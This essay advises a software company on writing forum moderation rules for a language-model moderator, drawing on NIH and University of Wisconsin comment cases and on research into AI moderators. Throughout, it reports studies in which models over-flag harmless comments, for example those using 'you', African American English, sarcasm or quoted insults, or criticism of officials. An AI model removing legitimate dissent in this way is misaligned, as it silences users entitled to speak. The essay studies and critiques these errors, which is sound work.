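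Garcia's last objection was that the filters skewed sharply against one view. A rule is *viewpoint-neutral* if it gives the same result for the same conduct whichever side the speaker takes. The filters formally met that standard because they hid "torture" whoever typed it. But EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting the activists, points out that people who favour animal testing don't usually call it torture. The court didn't decide whether the choice of which words to filter was by itself unlawful discrimination, because it had already found the policy unreasonable.

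Krasno won a similar case against the University of Wisconsin–Madison in August 2025, when another appeals court went further and found that the university's off-topic rule discriminated against Krasno's viewpoint (*Krasno v. Mnookin*, reproduced on animallaw.info). The university had posted about a dog being treated for cancer, and Krasno commented, contrasting its compassion for the dog with its treatment of laboratory animals. The university hid the comment but later conceded that it was on-topic.

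After Krasno sued, the university told its staff, as an example, that on a page about animal research they could hide a comment that merely praised Taylor Swift, but not one claiming that Swift wanted the research to stop. The distinction is sensible, but the guidance referred to the topic of the *page*, while the university argued in court that comments had to fit the *post*.

Judge Easterbrook dissented, comparing the comments to letters in an alumni magazine, whose editor can refuse letters on any subject. The comparison would suit a page that openly publishes a selection of comments, but it seems weaker for a thread where anyone can post and most comments appear without an editor choosing them.

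Neither ruling binds a private company. The software company can still learn from NIH's mistakes, though it should also consider the downsides of avoiding them. *Government Agencies Can’t Use Dumb Word Filters to Screen Social Media Comments*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that agencies without the staff to read comments will turn them off for everyone, including PETA. That worry was serious when the alternative was paying people to read every comment, but it is weaker now that a language model can read each one together with the post. But if NIH had told such a model only to hide "off-topic" comments, NIH would still have had no definition of its own, and the model would have applied whatever definition its training suggested.

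### Rules that communities don't write down

When a forum leaves a rule vague, its moderators' decisions gradually supply the details. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extract those details. The researchers combined about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017 with comments that had stayed up. For each of 97 communities, they trained a classifier to predict which comments the moderators had removed.

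The training method made it possible to see what each classifier had learned. The program cut each comment at random into a continuous run of words, *t*₁, and the text around it, *t*₂. The classifier gave each piece a pair of scores, *f*(*t*), one for "removed" and one for "kept". It then predicted the fate of the whole comment from their sum:

probabilities = softmax(*f*(*t*₁) + *f*(*t*₂)),

where softmax converts a pair of scores into two probabilities that add up to 1. Because the classifier had learned to score fragments, the researchers could later give it a single word or phrase and see how strongly it predicted removal in that community. "Tesla", for example, scored 0.84 in r/Games, a community about video games, but only 0.36 in r/politics.

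Some of the patterns matched a published rule. In a fantasy football community, "should I use" predicted removal, and the rules banned separate threads about a member's own team. Others were harder to explain. In r/Games, the names of some games and companies scored unusually high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed them for criticising game companies, which no general rule about civility or low quality obviously covers. The researchers suppose the moderators thought the criticism added nothing to the discussion, but didn't ask them. Place names such as "Utah" also scored high in r/Games, apparently because its moderators enforced their off-topic rule strictly.

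Giving a language model the published rules did not reveal these habits. The researchers asked ChatGPT to predict removals and scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted removals that were correct with the share of actual removals that the model found. ChatGPT averaged 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given its rules. A conventional classifier trained on each community's past decisions averaged 0.81. The rules helped in some communities, including r/Games, where they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.57 to 0.70. Current models might do better.

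The trained classifier's higher score doesn't make it the better moderator, because the score measures agreement with past decisions. If the moderators used to remove criticism of game companies, a classifier scores higher by learning to do the same.

For example, the researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned "mod", short for moderator, without criticising anyone, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. In the real comments they checked, moderators in 16% of the communities had removed more than 90% of those containing the word. That rate is inflated because half the comments in the data had been removed, whereas Reddit moderators typically remove only about 5%. After adjusting for this, a 90% rate in the data would mean that moderators removed roughly a third of all comments mentioning "mod", more than six times the usual rate.

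These are correlations, and the data didn't include the posts being answered, so nobody can tell whether a particular comment about Utah was relevant. But the software company could run a similar check on its own records before it writes an off-topic rule. If the word "refund" predicted removal, the company should find out why. It could then either publish a rule that explains the removals or stop making them.

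### An off-topic rule

The company could publish the following rule and give the moderation model the same text.

> Remove a reply as off-topic only if it has no reasonable connection with the subject of the post that opened the thread (including the post's pictures, tables and links), a claim the author makes in the post, a decision the post announces (including the reasons for it, its effects and whether it is right), or an earlier reply that is itself connected with the post. A reply can be on-topic without being polite, helpful or well argued. Treat praise and complaints alike. If you are unsure whether a reply is connected, treat it as on-topic.

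The rule refers to the post, rather than the page, to avoid the University of Wisconsin's confusion of the two. The second item protects people who dispute what a post claims. When the university posted about its proud alumni, Krasno replied by asking whether it was also proud of graduates who objected to its treatment of monkeys. The university hid the reply, but under this rule it is on-topic even if it is unwelcome.

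The fourth item lets a conversation develop, but only by one step. Without it, a member could ask about a rival product and nobody could answer. But if any reply could justify the next, a thread could move from prices to student budgets to cheap recipes.

The rule would have let NIH remove some of the activists' comments. "FREE THE BEAGLES" is unrelated to a post about Alzheimer's caregivers, and Krasno's comment about the infected cell would probably be off-topic too, unless the research behind the picture had used animals. NIH would also have had to remove comments on the same posts that praised its animal research. In Garcia's example of the researcher, the animal experiments would be on-topic if the post praised the researcher's career, but not if it reported a single study that used no animals.

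The model will also need some examples, preferably in pairs that differ only in the opinion. These replies are all to the price announcement.

| Reply | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You told us in March that the free plan was safe." | On-topic | It questions the decision |
| "Good. Free users were slowing everything down." | On-topic | It is about an effect of the decision |
| "Which other firms still have a free plan?" | On-topic | Customers need alternatives because of the decision |
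| "The new app icon is ugly." | Off-topic | The announcement has nothing to do with the icon |
| "The new app icon is lovely." | Off-topic | The announcement has nothing to do with the icon |

*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), a study of how people and language models steer online discussions, gave similar advice to the people who labelled its comments. They had to judge behaviour rather than opinions, check the surrounding messages and apply the same standard to every comment. They also had to consider whether a comment was constructive. That may be useful for deciding when a discussion needs help, but it would be a bad test for removal. A offers no alternative to the price change, so a moderator could easily call it unconstructive.

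### An unclear rule

An AI moderator should treat a reply as unclear only if the reply has no reasonable reading in the context of the post, the reply it answers and the rest of the thread. A reply is not unclear just because it is short, misspelled, ungrammatical, unusual in style or written in another language.

This standard is much stricter than whether the moderator understood the reply at first sight. Under a price announcement, "Too dear for us lot" is clear enough, but "Fghj fghj 88 plan plan ;;" is unclear even though it contains a relevant word. A reply with two reasonable readings is ambiguous rather than unclear in this sense, and the moderator may need to ask what the writer meant.

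To apply the rule, the model can write out the reply's most plausible meaning before it decides. If that meaning fits the thread, the reply passes. A language model can find a meaning in almost anything, so this will sometimes let gibberish through. That wastes a second or two of readers' time, but rejecting a meaningful reply could drive away someone who is still learning English.

A small forum could probably do without the rule. Its advertising rule will catch most automated junk, and the rest does little damage. The comment "resist devil really love no one your self" stayed up under an NIH post about Public Service Recognition Week, despite the ban on undecipherable language. The labelling guidance in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* classes minimal or vague comments as neutral, along with clarifying questions.

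### A limit on repetition

Even an on-topic reply can become a nuisance if somebody posts it thirty times. NIH had a rule against repetition but no number, so its moderators could decide that they had heard enough whenever they disliked the message. The company could instead use this wording:

> A member may make the same point up to three times in one thread. After that, a reply counts as repetition unless it adds a fact or an argument, or answers another member. The limit is the same for praise, complaints and every other kind of reply.

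The limit of three is arbitrary, and two or five would also work, as long as members know the number in advance. Answers are exempt because a critic who is asked ten questions may have to make the same point ten times. The limit should also cover the same point in new wording, or a member could get around it by changing "Reverse it" to "Undo this".

The limit applies to each member separately, so it wouldn't stop 400 customers from posting "Reverse it" once each. Those replies could bury a useful question about exporting files, as happened with the beagles and the caregivers. But a limit for the whole thread would silence people because others had already posted the same opinion, and it would restrict the most common opinion the most. It would be fairer to group near-identical replies under one heading that shows how many there are and lets readers open them. The company should group repeated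 praise, such as 400 copies of "Great news", in the same way.

The company should test all three rules before relying on them. Neumann and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive a model's decisions are to the wording of its prompt. The company could replace "no reasonable connection" with "no clear connection" and check whether the model removes more complaints. The paper also warns that communities may rewrite their rules to suit an AI system's misreadings. If the model kept removing C, adding C to the prompt as an example of a clear reply would be better than telling members to write standard English.

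### The rules applied to A, C and E

The forum has had no rule on relevance, clarity or repetition until now, so the company should announce these before enforcing them.

A is clear, and it is on-topic under the third item because "This is a mistake. Reverse it." is about whether the decision was right. The writer could post it twice more in the thread before reaching the limit. Under a later announcement about the app icon, the same complaint about prices would be off-topic, and so would a message thanking the company for them.

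C, "Free plan go, then the small ones sit outside the door", mentions the free plan and seems to describe how ending it will affect small customers. That reading is reasonable, so C isn't unclear. It's also on-topic because it describes an effect of the decision.

E is unrelated to the announcement and to every other reply, so the moderator could remove it under the off-topic rule. The advertising rule is the better reason because it is more specific and anyone can see that E is a shoe advert. If E had advertised a rival's free plan, it would have been on-topic, but the moderator should still have removed it as an advert.

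## Telling dissent and sharp criticism from abuse

Reply B passes the new rules on relevance and clarity, so a moderator who wanted to remove it would have to call it abusive. The forum's abuse rule still bans only attacks on people, and people often use the word "garbage" in attacks. Reply D does attack someone, but it is short and contains no swearing. A model that judges replies by how hostile they sound could easily confuse B and D.

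It is better to leave tone until last. For each reply, the model should answer four questions in this order:

1. What is the target: an idea, a product, a decision, somebody's conduct, or a person?
2. What form does the reply take: a reason, a verdict, mockery, an insult or a threat?
3. Does it attack people because of a group they belong to?
4. Is the tone harsh, and does a published rule cover tone?

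The quickest way to find the target is to ask what the harsh word describes. In B, "garbage" describes a plan, and in D, "idiot" describes Priya. If a reply has several targets, the model should go through the questions for each one.

A reply's form matters most when its target is a person. A reason gives readers something to check or argue with, such as a contradiction in a table, while a verdict like A only calls something good or bad. Members can condemn or mock a plan freely, but mocking or insulting Priya is an attack. A threat of harm is a violation whatever its target, including a threat to burn down an empty office. Threatening to cancel a subscription or to sue doesn't count as a threat of harm.

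The model should ask the third question about every reply, because people can attack a group without naming anyone or using a rude word. The company could put all this into its rule:

> Remove a reply as an attack on people if it insults or mocks a person or group, threatens anyone with harm, or treats people as inferior because of a group they belong to. Criticism of an idea, a product, a decision or something a person did is not an attack, however harsh the wording. The rule protects employees, customers and critics.

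The forum has no rule about tone, so the fourth question can't justify a removal there. A company that wants a tone rule should first consider how much ordinary argument it would catch. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used a language model to rate about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. About 22% contained some incivility. Governing parties had 38% lower odds of severe incivility than opposition parties. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tone rule would affect critics more than the people they criticise, even if moderators applied it fairly.

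### Incivility and intolerance

Communication researchers distinguish *incivility*, or rude expression, from *intolerance*, which denies some people equal standing. "This damn plan is useless" is uncivil but tolerant. "With respect, support jobs should go to people born here, because foreigners can't follow technical questions" is polite but intolerant. A tone filter would be more likely to remove the first.

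In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured how often incivility and intolerance occur separately. They labeled 2,030 memes for each, using a well-known test set that had classified memes only as hateful or not. Incivility covered vulgar language, attacks on individuals or groups, and attempts to discredit institutions. Intolerance had nine subtypes, including racism, threats of violence and calls to eliminate political opponents.

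| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | 50% | 6% |
| **Uncivil** | 13% | 31% |

Nearly a third of the uncivil memes were therefore tolerant, and about one in six of the intolerant ones were civil. The proportions on a software forum would be very different, since the test set's makers chose difficult memes and included a lot of hate. The labels also depended on who applied them. The two experts agreed well with each other but only moderately with a trained non-expert.

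The researchers then trained two small open models, LLaVA and Qwen. Trained on the single "hateful" label, LLaVA missed 75% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Trained on the separate labels, it missed 52% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the tolerant ones. With the same change, Qwen's miss rate fell from 58% to 36%, while its rate of wrongful flags rose from 4% to 9%. The two tests used different labels as the correct answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

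Herrmann and colleagues see this as a better balance without a substantial increase in over-flagging, but a forum owner might disagree. On the invented forum with 300 violations and 9,700 legitimate replies, a moderator with LLaVA's rates would catch 144 violations instead of 75, but would wrongly flag about 873 legitimate replies instead of 97. The separate labels also made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, which the researchers tested without further training. It wrongly flagged a little over a fifth of harmless memes under either scheme.

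Training Qwen on all three labels together was more promising, raising its accuracy on each label from 76–77% to 81–82%. Separate labels also let a forum owner see what a system is removing. The original "hateful" label covered most racism and religious intolerance, but only 35% of the memes that were intolerant of political opponents.

These two labels don't separate B from D, though. Both replies would probably count as uncivil and tolerant, since B is rude about a plan and D insults Priya without attacking a group. The forum still has to check whether the rudeness is aimed at a plan or a person.

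### The otome-game boundary rules

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-game fans, contains some of the clearest published rules on the targets of toxic posts. Otome games are romances in which the player, usually as the heroine, develops relationships with fictional men. The researchers collected 620,045 posts from Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo, labelled 4,308 of them by hand as toxic or not, and recorded the target of each toxic post.

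Players complain about these games constantly, so the researchers needed a rule for complaints. They decided that profanity and intensity don't turn criticism of a thing into an attack on a person. "This banner is garbage" (a banner is a limited-time prize draw) is not toxic, but "the people who made this banner are garbage" is, even though both express the same dissatisfaction. The rule also allows people to repeat a slur to object to it.

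Two annotators, both long-time players, first tried out the labels on 578 posts. Most of their disagreements involved either strong criticism of a thing, including posts that quoted slurs, or language about fictional characters. The researchers decided to allow criticism of how a character was written but to label "This character is a disgusting creep" as toxic, partly because fans who are attached to a character may take the insult as hostility towards themselves. The software company needn't copy that rule, and if its help menu has a cartoon mascot, it should let customers call the mascot a creep.

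The study also classifies "The developers are greedy" as toxic because it demeans the developers, but this example is harder to accept. Greed is an obvious explanation for a price rise, and a forum that bans the word makes it difficult to discuss the company's motives. The company should allow "greedy" as a judgment on its conduct and remove insults such as "greedy morons".

Even identifying the target took practice. After the annotators worked out shared definitions, their agreement about targets rose from 0.40 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Targets may be easier to identify in politics because they are often famous. For *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), two researchers sorted the targets of 100 comments using 18 categories, which separated politicians from their supporters and from wider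 groups, and their choices overlapped closely.

Asking a model to take the questions in order may not make it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that had the model identify possible targets, then check for toxicity, then match the two. Its F1 scores were 0.71 on Weibo and 0.60 on Reddit. A prompt with definitions, short reasons and five worked examples scored 0.82 and 0.78. Without the examples, this second prompt scored only 0.69 and 0.59, so the examples probably account for most of the difference. The reason to ask the four questions is that they follow the forum's rule and leave a record that people can check. To improve accuracy, the company should add examples, such as the two sentences about the banner.

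### Mistakes in both directions

In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers and two others studied a more bitter subject, arguments about generative AI in 25 Reddit communities. Three people labelled 766 posts, and the researchers compared ten automated detectors with those labels. GPT-5.4-mini, instructed to treat strong criticism as non-toxic by default, did best overall, but it still missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 others.

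| Missed toxic posts | | Wrongly flagged posts | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or mild derision towards people | 10 | Strong words about AI products or companies | 13 |
| Contempt for AI-generated content | 9 | Disagreement without insults | 9 |
| Quoting AI text, or venting with no clear target | 3 | Jokes, satire, quotations and remarks about oneself | 7 |
| A derogatory label in otherwise neutral text | 2 | Reports of harassment by the other side | 3 |

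Replies like B make up the largest group of wrongful flags. The detector also wrongly flagged nine people just for disagreeing and three for reporting harassment. It missed some real derision because the wording was sarcastic or mild. GPT-5-mini, a stricter detector in the same test, caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of its flags were wrong.

Some of the "misses" are also questionable. Under the study's codebook, a post is toxic if it calls an AI-generated clip "revolting garbage", but the otome study accepted "this banner is garbage" under the same general definition of toxicity. If the nine posts expressing contempt for AI-generated content insulted only the content, the software company would want to keep them on its forum, and the detector was right not to flag them. A company that buys a detector should therefore ask how its makers labelled insults to products, because the word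 "toxicity" in the brochure doesn't make that clear.

In the most polarised communities, the detector made 22 misses and 25 wrongful flags. Zhang and colleagues point out that these errors partly cancel out when they estimate how toxic a community is. But a moderator can't make up for removing one person's criticism by leaving up someone else's insult.

### Hard cases for the target rule

Criticism of a named person's work is partly about conduct and partly about the person. Early on, this forum's keyword filter left up "Priya should find a job that needs no arithmetic". This mocks Priya and gives readers nothing to check. "Priya has sent me three invoices that don't add up, and someone else should do the billing" could have harsher consequences for her, since the writer is asking the company to replace her. But it criticises her conduct and gives a reason, so it should stay.

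"Priya is incompetent" is a harder case. A sensible compromise is to allow judgments of how well someone does their job if the reply or the thread connects them to something that person did, and to allow more when the target has real power. The chief executive who chose to end the free plan should have to put up with customers calling them incompetent, and a minister or a regulator should have to put up with the same criticism. A billing clerk with no say in the decision has a better claim to protection. A more extreme example is a post in the otome study's codebook that calls regulators "brainless fools" for the rules they wrote. The codebook labels it toxic, and the software company's rule would also remove it because the phrase insults the regulators whatever they did. A model needs examples of acceptable criticism of officials, especially because models tend to associate political topics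 with toxicity.

People can exploit the distinction between a person and their work by wording an insult as a comment on the work. "Everything Priya touches is garbage" is worded this way, but it identifies no particular piece of work and is only about Priya, so the model should treat it as an insult.

Sarcasm hides both the target and the verdict, so the model can first restate the reply literally. "How generous of you to let us pay for what we had" becomes "You are charging us for something that was free", which criticises a decision. "Priya is clearly a mathematical genius" becomes "Priya is bad at maths", which mocks a person, unless the thread is about a particular invoice, in which case it may be criticism of her work. The restatement will sometimes be wrong. In the otome study, the detector for Weibo sometimes mistook sarcastic complaints about game companies for abuse. When Zhang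 and colleagues relabelled posts from 200 discussions with the whole thread in view, few labels changed, mainly on posts involving sarcasm, replies to abuse or unclear references to players or developers.

A member who writes "Please don't call Priya an idiot" is defending Priya, but a keyword filter would remove the reply. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and this member only mentions "idiot". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on replies that experts had written to challenge hate speech. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of them and labelled about 9% as hateful. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced such errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the company should still include a quoted insult among its examples.

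People sometimes use a slur about themselves or their friends because they have reclaimed it as a sign of pride or belonging. Explaining this in the prompt may not be enough. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight language-model systems' judgments of 300 posts with those of people from the affected communities. Agreement was close to chance, and the systems did worst on a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some systems' decisions and worsened others', but it consistently changed the words they used to explain them. When one system was told that reclaimed slurs were allowed, it also became more lenient towards hostile uses. The systems were mostly a couple of years old, so newer ones may do better. But the company shouldn't assume that a model follows a rule just because its explanations repeat the rule's words.

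The target rule helps least when many mild replies are sent to one person. Suppose 60 customers each write "Priya, why is my invoice wrong?" None of the replies is an attack, and the limit on repetition doesn't apply because each customer has asked only once. But reading all 60 may be worse for Priya than reading D.

The problem here is the thread as a whole, so a moderator should count how many replies are addressed to each person and alert staff when the number jumps. The company could then answer under its own name and ask members to send billing questions to a department. The moderator shouldn't label the sixtieth question abusive just because 59 other people had already asked. If someone had written "Everybody go and ask Priya about their invoice until she quits", the moderator could remove that reply as an attack.

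Similar posts aren't proof of a campaign, either. Zhang and colleagues flagged 191 clusters of otome posts that might have been coordinated, and about 64% of the clusters targeted game developers. Some may have been organised, but thousands of players who dislike the same update will also write similar things on the same day. The number of reader complaints also doesn't prove abuse. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, people on both sides of the argument used Reddit's reporting tools against each other.

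### Whether harsh tone drives people away

The target rule allows a lot of unpleasant language. Someone could object that harsh replies drive away other members, so leaving up B might reduce speech on the forum more than removing it would. Both studies by Zhang and colleagues use Perspective's definition of toxicity, which is based on a similar assumption and covers comments "likely to make you leave a discussion". But annotators who apply that definition guess what a reader would do, and don't check whether anyone left.

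There is some direct evidence for the objection in a study whose title states its main finding, *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. The study looked at toxic comments directed at the editors themselves, so it is better evidence for removing D than for removing B. Editors caught up in disputes may also have already been losing interest, which could explain the association.

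In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from a randomly chosen group of participants on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. They asked 742 users to install it, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the networks, though they should have spent more if toxicity mainly drove people away.

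That doesn't show that people enjoyed the toxic content. The researchers found signs that it arouses curiosity, which people can feel without enjoying what they see. The experiment also couldn't include anyone who had already quit because of abuse, and a feed full of strangers differs from a forum where customers want an answer. Users who saw less toxicity wrote posts that were less toxic, which supports the objection. A few rude replies might therefore make a whole thread ruder, even if nobody leaves.

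Some people would stay silent even if every reply were polite. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) collected 439 survey responses from members of twelve political communities on Reddit. Of the respondents who thought their opinion was in the minority, 72.1% stayed silent, and the group as a whole was half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. If a moderator removes A and B for their tone, customers who agree with them will see fewer people on their side and may keep quiet too.

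The evidence justifies removing insults to people, which the forum's rule already prohibits. It is much weaker for removing harsh words about a pricing plan, because none of these studies separates the two. A company that still wants a gentler forum can publish a rule against swearing, as long as it also removes praise such as "This plan is fucking brilliant". B would stay up under that rule, because "garbage" isn't a swear word. Moderators could stretch a broader rule against "negativity" or "hostile tone" as easily as "keep it constructive", and paired tests of praise and criticism would probably show that they were doing so.

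### The procedure applied to B and D

D is the easier decision. It insults Priya and mentions nothing that Priya did, so it can't count as criticism of conduct. The model should remove it as an attack on a person, even though it doesn't attack a group and its tone is fairly mild. The model should remove the freeloader remark for the same reason.

B criticizes the pricing plan and the cost table. "Garbage" is a judgment of the plan, and "contradicts itself" is a reason that readers can check against the table. B doesn't insult a person or attack a group. Its tone is harsh, but no published rule covers tone, so B stays. It would stay even if the table were consistent, because being wrong about the table isn't abuse.

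If the writer had written "Whoever wrote this pricing plan is garbage, and the cost table contradicts itself", the model should remove the reply, even though it names nobody. That would also remove the point about the table, but the writer could repost that point without the insult.

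## Reading short, odd or non-standard wording

The meaning of B and D is clear. C and very short replies are harder to interpret because readers have to supply what the writer left out. "Yes you are" could settle a friendly argument about who is paying for lunch, or complete an insult. Most people would look at the message above it. When a model receives only those three words, its decision has to depend on an assumed speaker and situation.

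Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the comment "Yes you are" toxic when it saw it alone. They wanted to know how many such mistakes could be explained by offensive words, and what models associate with the harmless comments they flag.

### Wrongful flags without offensive words

The researchers collected comments that human labellers had not marked as toxic, offensive or hateful. Two of their datasets, IsHate and SBIC, draw on several social platforms, and the third, Civil Comments, comes from about fifty English-language news sites. GPT-4o-mini separated comments containing insults, slurs or profanity from the rest. GPT-4o then judged every comment twice, first with a yes-or-no question and then with a toxicity rating from 1 to 5.

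Across the three datasets, 42% of GPT-4o's wrongful flags on the yes-or-no question fell on comments with no offensive term. With ratings, the share was 54% if a 3 counted as toxic and 24% if only a 4 or 5 did. The researchers summarize this loosely as roughly half.

Offensive words still made a large difference. On Civil Comments, GPT-4o flagged 49% of the harmless comments that contained an offensive term and less than 6% of those without one when asked the yes-or-no question. But the comments without one were about twenty times as common, so they received more than twice as many wrongful flags. A forum owner who stopped a model from overreacting to words like "garbage" could therefore be left with most of its mistakes.

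Wang and colleagues also compared eleven models on Civil Comments, five commercial and six open. All eleven made mistakes more often when a comment contained an offensive term. The commercial models had lower error rates than the open ones, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

Asking the models for explanations didn't help much. The explanation for "Can you read?" was that the writer probably meant to belittle someone's intelligence, which could apply to almost any curt question. The researchers therefore tried an indirect method.

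### The scenario probe

Researchers took harmless comments of fewer than ten words, with no offensive terms, that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-3.1 8B had wrongly flagged. They asked the model that had flagged each comment who was most likely to have written it, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated forum debate answering another user's argument.

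The next step was to measure which topics the model had added. For a topic *t*, a comment *c* and the imagined scenario *s*, the researchers calculated

*g* = sim(*t*, *s*) − sim(*t*, *c*),

where sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, using numerical representations of them. If *g* is positive, the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment was. The topic index for a model is the share of positive gaps minus the share of negative ones:

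*I* = P(*g* > 0) − P(*g* < 0).

If 80% of the scenarios were closer to politics than their comments and 20% were further away, the index for politics would be 0.6. A high index could just mean that a model associates all comments with politics, so the researchers also calculated the index for comments the model had correctly passed and subtracted the result from the first index.

In all three models, wrongly flagged comments had clearly higher indices for debate, conspiracy and politics, and a lower one for education. The differences for race and gender were mostly small. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged the fewest comments, but its flags had some of the strongest links to argument and politics.

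This doesn't prove that the models assumed a political quarrel and then penalized it. The scenarios came from a separate prompt, and Wang and colleagues don't treat them as a record of how a model reached its decision. One of the prompt's three examples also mentioned a politician, which may have encouraged political answers, though the subtraction should remove some of that effect.

To test causation, the researchers put different opening words before the same 5,000 harmless comments. The table gives the percentage that each model flagged.

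| Opening words | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a discussion about something, someone commented" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| "... about workplace, a colleague commented" | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| "... about politics, a politician commented" | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| "... about politics, a Democrat commented" | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| "... about politics, a Republican commented" | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

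Since the comments were identical, the opening words must have caused the differences, but the effect was small. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged comments more than twice as often when they were attributed to a Republican as when attributed to "someone", which amounts to 58 extra mistakes in 5,000. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figure was 8. Still, an operator who adds a poster's biography to the prompt should expect it to influence some decisions about the poster's comments.

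### Newer models and the word "you"

These models are all old now, and the newer evidence comes from different tests. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 flag harmless comments more often when they contain "you" or related words. They used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Among those that most human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of comments with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater's flag rate rose only from 6% to 10%.

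Changing the pronouns showed that the word "you" itself caused some of Haiku's flags. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of clearly harmless replies to other replies, replacing "you" with "they" reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. Making the opposite change in other harmless replies raised the share from 10% to 15%.

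This is a problem for a company forum, where people with complaints naturally address the company. "You told us in March that the free plan was safe" is probably more likely to be wrongly flagged than "They told us in March that the free plan was safe". Asking a narrower question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the researchers asked Haiku about personal attacks on Wikipedia and abuse on Reddit, it still flagged harmless comments containing "you" more often than other harmless comments, by about 8 percentage points on Wikipedia and 5 on Reddit.

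Showing Haiku the comment being answered didn't help either. Haiku already tended to rate replies as more toxic the deeper they were in a thread, which the human ratings didn't support, and this tendency grew when it saw that comment. People seem to make better use of context. In a set of about 9,900 replies, raters who saw the comment being answered called 1.2% of them toxic, while a different group who saw each reply alone called 7.2% toxic.

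Models don't always follow the exceptions written into a rule. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models a rule about offensive wording that excluded mild, joking and quoted uses. The models often flagged these uses anyway. The researchers based the correct answers on another model's scores and checked a sample against human judgments, so the exact error rates are less certain than the general tendency to ignore the exceptions.

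Models can also assume a context that excuses abuse. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on short, self-contained sentences and found all four at least 95% accurate when hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. But one model, Hy4 Preview, interpreted "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, while labelling the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It missed 30 hateful sentence patterns when they were about women, and for 22 of those, its explanation reinterpreted the abuse in a similar way. So a moderator that looks for an innocent reading has to look equally hard whoever the reply is about.

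### Dialect and second-language writing

African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, which automated moderators have long misread. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five datasets. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review this work in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* and point out that part of the bias came from the human labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

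The problem persisted after 2019. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored African American English on average 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. The number of extra removals would depend on the toxicity score at which replies are removed.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only labels from African American annotators who spoke the dialect. Among tweets with no anger, SpanEmo, a popular detector, wrongly found it in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. The error rate of GPT-based models was also more than twice as high for African American English. Both the detectors and the annotators from outside the dialect's community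 gave more weight to swearing than the dialect's speakers did.

Expressing anger doesn't break a rule, and the tweets are more than a decade old. But a company that banned a "hostile tone" would have its model make much the same judgment, and would probably remove more replies from Black customers. Far fewer studies directly measure how often current language models remove posts in the dialect than measure scores and emotions.

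For second-language writers, the evidence is newer and more mixed. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with native speakers' rewrites of the same content. On a five-point scale, Japanese readers rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for qualities such as intelligence and 0.49 lower for qualities such as trustworthiness. All six models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gap for intelligence and similar qualities was slightly larger than the human readers' gap.

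In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers. Six other models reviewed both versions and scored them almost equally. But every reviewer preferred confident versions to hedged ones, in one case seven times as often.

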